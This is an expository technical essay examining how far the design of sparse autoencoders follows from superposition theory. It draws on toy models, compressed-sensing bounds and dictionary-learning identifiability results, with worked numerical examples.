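# From superposition theory to sparse autoencoders: how much of the method follows from the theory

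## Background: features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, hoping to split that activity into parts a person can understand. According to superposition theory, the larger network represents its input using more features than it has dimensions. It represents these features as overlapping directions, few of which are active at once. Researchers often present sparse autoencoders as following from this theory. Whether they are right depends on the theory's exact claims, what a sparse autoencoder consists of, and what it would take to derive the method from the theory.

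### Neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In many layers, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron, so a layer with 512 neurons produces activation vectors of length 512. The obvious way to interpret such a layer is to look at which inputs make each neuron fire.

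This often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined a small language model with a layer of this size. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, which have no obvious connection. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic, and an analyst learns rather little about the input from knowing that it fired.

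The neuron may therefore be the wrong unit. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in Korean. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space whose axes are the neurons, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which gave superposition theory its current form, points out that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text, and that only the step from features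 to activation vector is linear. It also considers three working definitions of "feature" without settling on one, so the theory's central term has no fixed meaning.

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features almost perpendicular directions. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature produces a false signal, called interference, in readouts along other features' directions. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate interference if its features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Overlapping features then seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out small false signals. They showed that training can produce such arrangements in toy models, which are small networks trained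 on artificial data.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since a single neuron's axis can lie partly along the directions of many features. But a polysemantic neuron does not by itself establish superposition, which is a claim about the angles between feature directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two neurons. If two features lie along the two neuron axes, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and neither feature interferes with the other.

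### The standard sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold, every activation vector is a weighted sum of a few directions from a large unknown set. The set is the dictionary, and finding both the directions and the weights from data is dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder is a cheap, approximate way of doing it. The version in *Towards Monosemanticity* has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector x of length n and turns it into a longer list f of m numbers:

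f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Here W_e is a matrix with one row of weights for each entry of f, the vectors b_d and b_e are offsets that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry f_i is the activity of one hidden unit, or latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the latents:

x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i d_i

Each d_i is a direction of length one in activation space, and together these directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions so as to lower the average of

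loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty on the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on most inputs. The number λ sets how much the reconstruction error may rise for a given reduction in activity. The length of d_i is fixed because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every f_i and lengthening every d_i to match.

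For example, suppose a sparse autoencoder takes two-dimensional activation vectors and has three latents, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses these same directions as its weights, b_d = (1, 2), every entry of b_e is −0.5, and λ = 0.1. The input is x = (3, 2).

Subtracting b_d leaves (2, 0), which is twice d₁. The encoder weights turn this into 2, −1.2 and −1.2, where the negative values are interference from overlapping directions. Adding b_e gives 1.5, −1.7 and −1.7, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so f = (1.5, 0, 0). The decoder returns (1, 2) + 1.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 2). The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.15, for a loss of 0.40. The L0, the number of active latents, is 1. The autoencoder activates the right latent, but at 1.5 instead of the true value of 2.

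The autoencoder does worse when two features are present at once. Suppose the input contains d₁ in amount 2 and d₂ in amount 1, so that x − b_d = (1.4, 0.8). The encoder weights give 1.4, −0.2 and −1.48, and after the offset and the ReLU only the first latent is active, at 0.9. The second latent is inactive even though its feature is present, because the first feature contributes −1.2 to its input, which outweighs the second feature's own contribution of 1. The squared error rises to 0.89. If the two features rarely occur together, this failure adds little to the average loss, which is why so much of the theory depends on sparsity.

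The method can give striking results on real activations. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% where the latent's activity is high and 25% where it is barely active. No single neuron picks out Arabic script in this way. The latent's direction has sizeable components on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity tracks the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers say they picked this example because it is easy to analyse, so it is a favourable one.

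Bricken and colleagues call their latents "features". Shi and colleagues distinguish the two terms because recovery is supposed to establish whether a latent matches a feature of the network. The distinction is worth keeping because latents are part of the sparse autoencoder, not the network under study.

### What the formulas leave to the researcher

The three formulas look like a complete recipe. They contain at least six decisions, however, and somebody had to make each of them.

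| Choice | Where it sits in the formulas | What Bricken and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder form | the map from x to f | one linear map and a ReLU, with weights separate from the decoder's |
| Sparsity penalty | the second term of the loss | the sum of the latents' activities |
| Sparsity level | λ | several values, which they compared through inspection and indirect measures |
| Dictionary size | m | 512 to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons |
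| Reconstruction target | the first term of the loss | the activation vector itself, under squared error |
| Training procedure | nowhere | about 8 billion activation vectors, the Adam optimiser, and periodic resets of latents that had stopped firing |

Dictionary size varies widely, even within one study of a single layer. In that study, the expansion factor (the dictionary size divided by the length of the activation vector) ranges from 1 to 256. Shi and colleagues stress that the researcher chooses the dictionary size without knowing how many features the network has.

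Bricken and colleagues state that theory and experiment support their changes to the ordinary autoencoder. But they made the changes at different times, and the changes can interact, so they offer "intuition and anecdotal evidence" instead of rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes). They also had no single score to optimise. They tried a measure of total information but dropped it because it did not generally agree with how interpretable the latents seemed to them or with how sparsely those latents fired. Instead, they read examples, checked how often latents fire, measured reconstruction error and tested on toy problems. The design therefore came partly from trial and judgement. This does not count against the results, but one cannot assume that each part of the design follows from superposition.

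### Two senses of "derived"

The claim that sparse autoencoders come from superposition theory can mean two quite different things.

One is the historical question of whether the theory prompted people to use the method. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) say that a hypothesis about features led to a test in toy models and then to a practical tool, and they present this sequence as a model for other research. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives a similar account, in which sparse coding (another name for dictionary learning) extracts features from superposition. This history is broadly fair, though the technique is older than the theory. Shi and colleagues trace sparse coding back to Olshausen and Field in 1996, and note that Arora and colleagues had already used it in 2018 to separate the senses of a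 word in its embedding.

The other meaning of "follows" is logical, that the theory's premises determine the method's design. A theory can inspire a tool without determining how to build it. Three premises are enough to start with: activation vectors are weighted sums of feature directions, there are more features than dimensions, and few features are active on any one input.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, make the question rigorous by writing the assumptions as a generative model, a description of how hidden concepts produce the observed data, and asking whether the data then admit only one explanation. In one of their examples, an observer sees two symbols, u and v, equally often. There could be two equally common concepts, one of which always produces u and the other always v. Or one concept could occur three quarters of the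 time and produce u in two cases out of three and v in the third, while a rarer concept always produces v. Both explanations predict equal shares of u and v. Yet under the first, an observer who sees a v can be certain which concept produced it, while under the second, either concept is equally likely. More data of the same kind would never decide between the two explanations, so choosing one would require a further assumption, and the answer would depend on that assumption.

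Even if the three premises did single out one correct set of directions, several algorithms might be able to find it, and the theory might not determine which sparse autoencoder method to use. *From superposition to sparse codes* mentions an early gap between the theory and the method. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from a few measurements, assumes that the measurement directions are known, but in a trained network they are unknown.

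### Why the answer matters, and four verdicts

If a design choice does not follow from the theory, the latents may reflect that choice, and an analyst may mistake its effects for facts about the network. Greenspan and colleagues give a typical case, in which a single latent for "scientist" may split into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary. If nothing in the theory fixes the dictionary size, we cannot determine from the sparse autoencoder alone whether the network has one scientist feature or a feature for each scientist.

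The same worry applies to the other choices. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every encoder design carries assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space, so changing the design can reveal some concepts and hide others. Their experiments on artificial data and real activations support this for the designs they compared. Squires and Ravikumar cite earlier findings that the same sparse autoencoder, trained on the same data, can extract very different concepts when only the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of training, changes. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to edit a model's behaviour through the autoencoder's latents, because what looks like the same edit to a concept changes the activations differently from one training run to the next.

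Each design choice can relate to the theory in one of four ways. The verdicts concern only whether a choice follows from the theory. Evidence may still strongly support a choice that the theory leaves open.

- The theory dictates a choice if the premises permit only one option. The decoder adds up weighted directions because, on the theory, that is what an activation vector is.
- The theory narrows a choice if the premises rule out some options and leave several standing. The dictionary needs more latents than the activation vector has entries, but the premises do not say how many more.
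- The theory leaves a choice open if the premises have no bearing on it. Nothing about superposition favours one batch size over another in training.
- The theory speaks against a choice if the choice conflicts with a premise. A designer who forced all the dictionary directions to be perpendicular would cap their number at the number of dimensions, and the theory has more features than that.

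## Stating the problem: what the toy models show and assume

To judge whether a design choice follows from superposition theory, we need a version of the theory exact enough to calculate with. The best candidate is Elhage and colleagues' toy model. It is small enough for anyone to inspect every weight, and the researchers know the correct answer because they generated the features themselves.

### The model

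In the toy model, x is the list of true feature values and h is the activation vector, whereas x was the activation vector in the formulas for the sparse autoencoder.

There are n features. Each value x_i is zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that a feature is active is therefore p = 1 − S. In the main experiments, every feature has the same p, and features are active independently of one another.

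The network squeezes the n values into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wx

Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction of feature i, so h is the weighted sum that the linear representation hypothesis describes. The network then tries to get all n values back:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

For feature i, this means taking the dot product of h with W_i, adding a learned offset b_i (the bias), and applying the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to lower the average of

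loss = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i matters. It represents the fact that some features are more useful than others in real tasks. For example, a floppy-ear feature is more useful than most for telling dog breeds apart.

The readout has the same form as the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder, and Shi and colleagues put both in the class of decoders that apply a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. But the toy network learns W and is trained against the true x, while a sparse autoencoder is trained only on h.

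### Why a linear network gains nothing from overlap

Suppose first that the readout has no ReLU. Adapting earlier work on linear networks, and assuming Gaussian inputs, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as roughly

Σ I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, because a feature's direction has length about one if the network represents it and zero if not. The second sum is a penalty for interference and grows when two directions overlap.

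With two equally important features and a single dimension, W is a pair of numbers, w₁ and w₂, and the expression simplifies to 1 + (1 − w₁² − w₂²)². Its minimum is 1, which W = [1, 0] reaches by keeping one feature and dropping the other. W = [1, −1], which represents both features, gives 2. In general, a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

In a linear readout, making features rarer does not change the balance between the benefit of representing an extra feature and the harm from interference. One active feature is enough to produce a false signal in another feature's output, so the benefit and the harm shrink together as features become rarer.

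### What the ReLU changes

To see how a ReLU alters the balance, Elhage and colleagues group the inputs by how many features are active. When p is small, nearly all inputs have no active feature or just one. An input with no active feature causes an error only if some bias is positive. For inputs with one active feature, taken at its full value of 1, the loss is

Σ I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

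The interference term is now inside a ReLU. If two directions have a negative dot product, the false signal is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the overlap causes no error. With a negative bias, the ReLU also zeroes the false signal from small positive overlaps.

The bias that removes interference also lowers the readouts of active features. Suppose two features have directions of length one with a dot product of 0.2. When only the first feature is active, at value 1, the second feature's readout is 0.2. A bias of −0.2 removes this false signal but also lowers the first feature's readout to 0.8. The network can compensate by lengthening both directions until their squared length is 1.25 and using a bias of −0.25, which gives the correct readouts of 1 and 0. This correction is exact only when the active feature has value 1. A value of 0.5 gives a readout of 0.375, and any value below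 0.2 gives zero. Elhage and colleagues observed trained networks making an adjustment of this kind, with slightly negative biases and lengthened directions.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition uses the weights W = [1, −1] and no bias. The activation is a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, and the network reconstructs the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

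| Input (x₁, x₂) | h | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | exact |
| (0.7, 0) | 0.7 | (0.7, 0) | exact |
| (0, 0.7) | −0.7 | (0, 0.7) | exact |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | second feature lost, first too small |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | (0, 0) | both lost |

The network recovers every input with at most one active feature, at any strength, and fails only when both are active. The error on each feature is then the smaller of the two values, and the square of that value averages 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², and the loss adds the two squared errors, so the expected loss is p²/3.

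The weights W = [1, 0] instead give the first feature the whole dimension. The network then misses the second feature every time it occurs, so the expected loss is p/3. Sharing the dimension therefore multiplies the loss by p. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, superposition cuts the loss to a hundredth.

A better readout could not fully correct the failures. The inputs (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0) both produce h = 0.3, so no readout can tell them apart from h alone. It can only pick the more likely explanation. At p = 0.01, the odds that h = 0.3 comes from one active feature rather than two are about 140 to 1. This is the basic justification for preferring sparse explanations of an activation vector, and it depends entirely on p being small.

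Shi and colleagues use the same weights to compare readouts, but with features that are either on (1) or off (0). They score a readout by the share of a feature's variance that it explains. For the ReLU readout this share is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01, and approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear readout explains exactly half at any p, because the two features contribute equally to the variance of h and rarity reduces both contributions equally. An analyst who tested this network with a linear probe (a linear map trained to predict a property from activations) might conclude that it represents neither feature well, though a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

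### Phase changes and geometry

When features are active often, W = [1, −1] is no longer the best choice. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the exact loss for two features in one dimension without a bias. He found that when activity is common and both features are important, the best weights are close to [1/√2, 1/√2]. Both outputs then equal the average of the two values, so the network no longer distinguishes the features. With equal importance, these weights have an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4, compared with p²/3 for [1, −1], and the two losses are equal at p = 4/7. McGrath reports that the best weights appear to jump from one arrangement to the other.

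Elhage and colleagues call such jumps phase changes. They trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying p from 1 to 0.01 and the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times the first's. Depending on the combination, the network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in superposition, and the boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, replicated the result but found that the map of outcomes looks quite different with other activation functions, so the boundaries reflect this readout as much as superposition.

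The same pattern appears with more features. With 20 features of declining importance and 5 dimensions, a linear network always kept the 5 most important features. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As features became active less often, it represented more of them, and the overlaps affected the less important features first.

*Toy Models of Superposition* studied these arrangements in trained networks with n = 400 equally important features and m = 30 dimensions. It estimated the number of features each network represented by adding up the squared lengths of the columns of W, then divided the 30 dimensions by that number. The resulting number of dimensions per feature stayed near one half over a wide range of sparsity. The features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, with each pair sharing one dimension as in W = [1, −1]. At other sparsity levels,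 the paper found triangles (2/3 of a dimension per feature), tetrahedra (3/4) and pentagons (2/5).

Shi and colleagues analyze the triangle, three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. When only one feature is active, with value t, the other two readouts are −t/2 and the ReLU sets them to zero, so recovery is exact. When all three are active with equal values, the directions cancel and h is zero, as it would be for an empty input. So even when the directions are spread as evenly as possible, recovery depends on which features occur together.

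Elhage and colleagues say the shapes seem "too elegant to be true" and may partly be quirks of the toy model. Redwood's result supports this suspicion, since changing only the activation function altered the map of outcomes.

### A proof for a close relative of the model

The two-feature calculation does not show how much superposition can help in larger networks. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove bounds for nearly the same network in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. They replace the ReLU with an odd power t^q, drop the bias, make all features equally important, and draw active values from a distribution symmetric about zero. An odd power also suppresses small false signals. For example, cubing turns 0.2 into 0.008.

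The gain is how far the best weights bring the loss below that of a network that always outputs zero. With a linear readout or perpendicular directions, it is of order pm. With superposition, it reaches order pm^q if there are more than m^q features and p is at most about m^(−q). For ten dimensions and cubing (m = 10, q = 3), that means over a thousand features, each active on at most about one input in a thousand, and a gain larger by a factor of order 100. The bounds ignore constant factors, so these figures are only a rough scale. When features are active more often, the upper and lower bounds no longer match, and simulations with 10 and 15 dimensions did not settle which is closer to the truth. The theorem also concerns the best possible weights, which training may not find.

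### The premises a recovery method inherits

Elhage and colleagues propose three responses to superposition, one of which is to estimate W and x from a trained network's activation vectors. Any method for doing this needs assumptions about how h was produced, and the toy model is the obvious source for them.

The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, and several other groups have replicated this, so that result is secure. However, Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expect superposition to occur in real networks too, but are much less sure about the geometry. Their main check is that real networks, like the toy ones, contain polysemantic neurons. This is weak support, because Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arise from random initialisation even when the network has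 room to give every feature its own dimension. Most of the remaining premises are assumptions the researchers built into the model.

The toy models assume that features are linear and one-dimensional. The equation h = Wx gives each feature one direction, so the network cannot represent features in any other way. Elhage and colleagues describe a possible nonlinear format, which packs two numbers into one by rounding the first down to one decimal place and storing the second in the digits after it, so that 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.352. They doubt that networks do this widely, since later layers could not easily use the result.

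Some evidence for linearity comes from outside the toy model. Researchers had trained a network on moves in the board game Othello and found that linear probes could not recover whether a square was black or white, though a nonlinear probe could. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the toy model paper, predicted that the network might be using different features linearly. Neel Nanda then found that a linear probe works well if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "the opponent's". The prediction could have failed, so its success is some evidence for linearity. But the episode also shows that linearity is hard to refute, because after a failed test a defender can always propose another set of features.

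The toy model also assumes sparsity, which is set by S, and shows only that superposition appears when features are rare enough. The evidence that real features are rare comes from observation: most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most places in an image do not contain a dog's head. This is persuasive for specific features like these, but it does not give a value for p. Real features also surely differ in how often they occur, whereas the main experiments use the same p for every feature.

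The features are independent because each gets its own random draw. The loss of p²/3 depends on this, because p² is the chance that two independent features occur together. If the two features always occurred together, W = [1, −1] would fail on every input that contained them, however rare they were. Elhage and colleagues relaxed this assumption by also training networks on correlated features, and got different arrangements.

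The feature values in the data are also chosen to be non-negative. With W = [1, −1], a first feature of −0.7 would give h = −0.7, which the network would decode as a second feature of 0.7. The ReLU readout therefore needs this assumption, but superposition in general does not, since the values in Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's model are negative as often as positive. A sparse autoencoder with ReLU latents makes the same assumption.

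Finally, the toy model has a finite number of features because the researchers set n, though the network does not represent all n of them. Once n is much larger than m, adding features does not change how many the network learns, while doubling m doubles that number. A researcher can tell which features the toy model represents in h by measuring the columns of W. Nobody has those columns for a trained language model, and the working definition that Elhage and colleagues favour provides no way to count its features. It defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron.

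## Checking that recovery is possible: compressed sensing and dictionary learning

The toy model turns n feature values x into an activation vector h = Wx with only m entries. Compressed sensing recovers x from h when the directions W are already known. Sparse autoencoders are used for the harder problem of dictionary learning, where W is also unknown, but compressed sensing shows how sparsity helps with both problems.

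### Known directions

Since n is larger than m, the equation h = Wx has infinitely many solutions, but requiring x to be sparse can leave only one. Suppose two different lists of values, each with at most k non-zero entries, give the same h. Their difference v has at most 2k non-zero entries and satisfies Wv = 0, so some set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero even though the weights are not all zero. If every dependent set contains more than 2k directions, no two such lists exist, and h determines x. This requirement is called the spark condition. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses it in a theorem about trained classifiers.

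The three-latent dictionary used earlier, with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), fails the condition for k = 2, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. For example, the vector (1.4, 0.8) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and 0.8d₁ − d₃. We can rule out the second decomposition only by also assuming that feature values are non-negative.

A unique solution is of little use if we can't find it. With 4,096 features, there are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten active ones, which is too many to try. L1 minimisation avoids this search by picking, among all x that satisfy Wx = h, the one with the smallest Σ|x_i|. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. In the example, the non-negative solutions are (2 + 1.2t, 1 + t, t) for t ≥ 0. The entries sum to 3 + 3.2t, which is smallest at t = 0. This gives the true values of 2 and 1, whereas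 the one-pass encoder missed the second feature.

It is not obvious that the smallest sum should belong to the sparsest list. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that it does if the directions overlap little enough. They measured overlap by the coherence μ, the largest absolute dot product between any two directions of length one. L1 minimisation recovers every x whose number of active features satisfies

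k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

To see why, let x be the true list and x + v another solution, so that Wv = 0, and write V for the sum of all |v_j|. Taking the dot product of Wv = 0 with W_i gives |v_i| ≤ μ(V − |v_i|), so no |v_i| can exceed μV/(1 + μ). The absolute values of v at the k active features therefore add up to at most kμV/(1 + μ), which is less than V/2 under the condition above. Moving from x to x + v lowers the sum of absolute values by less than V/2 at the active features and raises it by more than V/2 everywhere else, so the true list has the smallest sum. It is also the sparsest, because the same argument would give any other solution with k or fewer active features the smallest sum, and only one list can have it.

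Coherence compares directions two at a time, and the proof allows for the worst case, in which all the overlaps push the same way. The restricted isometry property, which Candès and Tao introduced, concerns whole groups of directions. It holds with constant δ if every v with at most 2k non-zero entries satisfies

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Wv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

In other words, W nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse list. The left-hand inequality keeps different k-sparse lists from producing the same or nearly the same h. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) quotes the standard threshold: if δ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41, L1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse x, and the recovery is stable when h contains noise. Random directions have this property with high probability once m reaches some constant times k log(n/k), but the property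 is hard to verify for a particular matrix. With ten active features out of 4,096, a direct check would have to test more than 10⁵³ groups of directions.

### A layer with 512 dimensions and 4,096 features

How many active features do these guarantees allow in practice? Two more formulas are needed to get numbers. The Welch bound limits how far apart n directions can be in m dimensions:

μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

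For m = 512 and n = 4,096, the coherence is at least 0.041. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2012) showed that, for random directions, L1 minimisation recovers a given k-sparse x with high probability if m is at least about 2k ln(n/k) + 5k/4 + 1. The restricted isometry argument does not specify these constants.

| Guarantee | Directions | Inputs covered | Most active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unique sparsest x exists (spark) | any 512 of them independent | every combination | 256 |
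| L1 finds x (random-direction formula) | random | any given x, with high probability | about 50 |
| L1 finds x (coherence) | as spread out as the Welch bound permits | every combination | 12 |
| L1 finds x (coherence) | random, with a typical μ near 0.23 | every combination | 2 |

For random directions, the same decoder is guaranteed to recover about 50 active features by the random-direction formula, but only 2 by the coherence argument. The coherence argument covers every combination of features, including those whose overlaps all add up, while the random-direction formula allows a few combinations to fail. Shi and colleagues note that when n is much larger than m, coherence can be used to prove recovery only up to a k of order √m, however good the dictionary. The figure of 12 is therefore a limit of the proof, and recovery may well succeed beyond it. But the figure of 50 depends on the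 directions being random, and nobody has shown that a trained network's directions are.

### A ceiling on superposition

Elhage and colleagues use compressed sensing for a different purpose, which is to limit how much superposition is possible. They start from the result that recovery needs m = Ω(k log(n/k)), where Ω means "at least some constant times". On average, k = n(1 − S) features are active, so n/k is 1/(1 − S) and the bound becomes

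m = Ω(−n(1 − S) log(1 − S))

If the toy network's readout recovers x from h, then W and the readout together form a compressed-sensing scheme, so the bound applies to them. It limits how many features can be recovered at a given width m. This limit grows in proportion to m and rises as features become rarer. Reducing the probability that a feature is active from 1/100 to 1/1,000 raises the limit by a factor of about 6.7.

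*Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) proves that the k log(n/k) requirement is tight for stable recovery. A decoder is stable if its error is at most a constant times the distance between the true x and the nearest k-sparse list. Stability makes the logarithm necessary. If the values are exactly sparse and there is no noise, 2k dimensions are enough in principle, which gives the 256 in the table. Real feature values are unlikely to be exactly sparse, so the k log(n/k) requirement is the relevant one.

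The bound is an upper limit that applies even to the best possible decoder. It does not show how to decode, and it does not imply that training brings a network anywhere near that limit. It also does not help a researcher who does not know W.

### Reading features with one linear map

L1 minimisation solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation vector, whereas a network's next layer takes dot products with fixed weights, which is much simpler. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to read every feature to within an error ε, for every x with at most k non-zero entries, each between −1 and 1.

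A width of order k² log(n)/ε² is enough. If ε is fixed below 1/2, n is large and k grows no faster than log n, a width of Ω((k²/log k) log(n/k)) is also necessary. Apart from logarithmic factors, the required width is therefore quadratic in k, whereas L1 minimisation needs only a linear one.

The proof of necessity finds a combination of features that causes too large a readout error when m is too small. The dot products of every readout direction with every feature direction form an n × n table. A perfect readout would give the identity matrix, but the table has rank at most m, and a matrix of low rank cannot be close to the identity everywhere. If m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem from graph theory then implies that some readout receives this much interference from at least 2k features. At least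 k of them interfere with the same sign, and when those k are active together, the false signal exceeds ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU does not avoid the problem. Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds for features that are on or off, even if the readout can add an offset and apply any increasing function. A standard sparse autoencoder's encoder has this form. The two-feature network with W = [1, −1] does not contradict the bound, because its ReLU readout fails when both features are active.

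The quadratic requirement arises because the readout must work for every combination of active features. Vompa instead fixes a set of active features before drawing the directions at random. Interference from k features reaches about k/√m if every contribution has the same sign, but only about √(k/m) if the signs vary. A width of order k log n is then enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability. With 512 dimensions, 4,096 features, no noise, a permitted error of 1/2 and a failure probability of 10%, Vompa's formula guarantees a successful readout for only 5 active features. This result also depends on the directions being random. Vompa points out that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, in which case their interference does not average out.

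### Unknown directions

Dictionary learning can at best recover W up to the order and scale of the feature directions, because relabelling the features, or doubling the length of a direction while halving the feature's values, leaves the data unchanged. Without sparsity it cannot do even this, because countless other sets of directions fit the activation vectors equally well.

Hillar and Sommer showed in 2015 that sparsity can be enough to determine W from the data. Suppose W satisfies the spark condition and the data contain enough examples of the different combinations of k features. Then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k active entries per example, equals W up to order and scale. *From superposition to sparse codes* relies on this result to claim that sparse coding can undo superposition.

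Suppose k = 2. All activation vectors that contain only features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those that contain only features 1 and 3 lie in another. With enough examples in each plane, any other dictionary that fits the data must also have pairs of directions that span these planes. The planes meet in a single line, which is the direction of feature 1. The data therefore determine a feature's direction when the feature occurs with different features in different examples.

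*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) extends uniqueness to dictionaries of other sizes. It assumes non-negative features and a version of the left-hand restricted isometry inequality. Under these assumptions, no dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer active features per input than the true one. A dictionary with fewer directions can describe every input exactly only if it sometimes uses at least twice as many active features. By analogy, if the single word "sidewalktree" replaced "tree" and "sidewalk", one word would describe both together, but describing a tree on its own would take a second word to cancel the sidewalk.

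This theorem requires a rich range of values for every possible combination of k features. Even for k = 3, there are 11 billion combinations of 4,096 features, more than the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used for training. The argument with planes suggests that far fewer combinations would be enough, but some variety is essential because the data can't be used to separate two features that always occur together.

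A one-sided dependence already causes trouble. Suppose "animal" is active whenever "dog" is, with directions a and b and values s and t. For any λ ≥ 0,

s·a + t·b = (s + λt)·a + t·(b − λa)

The right-hand side has the same number of active features and the same non-negative values, but a different direction for "dog". Peng and colleagues use this identity to show that such data do not determine the directions. We can still tell from the data when each feature is active, because s + λt is positive on the same inputs as s. This may be enough for an analyst who wants to know which inputs contain a dog, but it is less useful for one who wants to edit the network along the "dog" direction.

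### Algorithms with guarantees

A unique answer may still be hard to compute. Dictionary learning usually alternates between estimating the values for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for fixed values. With an L1 penalty, each step is manageable by itself, but the joint problem is not convex, so the procedure can converge to a wrong dictionary.

In 2012, Spielman, Wang and Wright gave the first efficient algorithm with a proof of exact recovery. It works when the values are random and at most about √m features are active at once. But it requires a square dictionary, with as many directions as dimensions, so it excludes superposition.

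Arora, Ge and Moitra removed this restriction soon afterwards. Their algorithm compares pairs of activation vectors. Two vectors that share an active feature tend to have a large dot product, so the vectors containing a given feature form a cluster, from which the algorithm estimates the feature's direction. The proof requires low coherence and limits the number of active features to about √m/log m times an unspecified constant, where m is the number of dimensions. For 512 dimensions, √m/log m is around 4. The proof also requires the features' non-zero values to average zero and never be close to zero. The toy model's values, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, satisfy neither condition. So algorithms with guarantees exist for dictionaries in superposition, but the original guarantees do not cover even the toy data that superposition theory started from.

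### Whether activation vectors are sums in the first place

All of these results assume h = Wx. Identifiability theory, the study of when data determine the variables behind them, offers a way to derive it. Suppose a set of underlying variables generates an input, such as an image, through an unknown nonlinear process, and a network learns to classify the input. *From superposition to sparse codes* builds on a theorem of Reizinger and colleagues that the activation vector is a linear function of the underlying variables at the global minimum of the classification loss. The theorem assumes equal numbers of variables and dimensions, as the paper acknowledges, so it does not cover superposition, where there are more variables than dimensions. Without that restriction, it would be a good foundation for the linear representation hypothesis.

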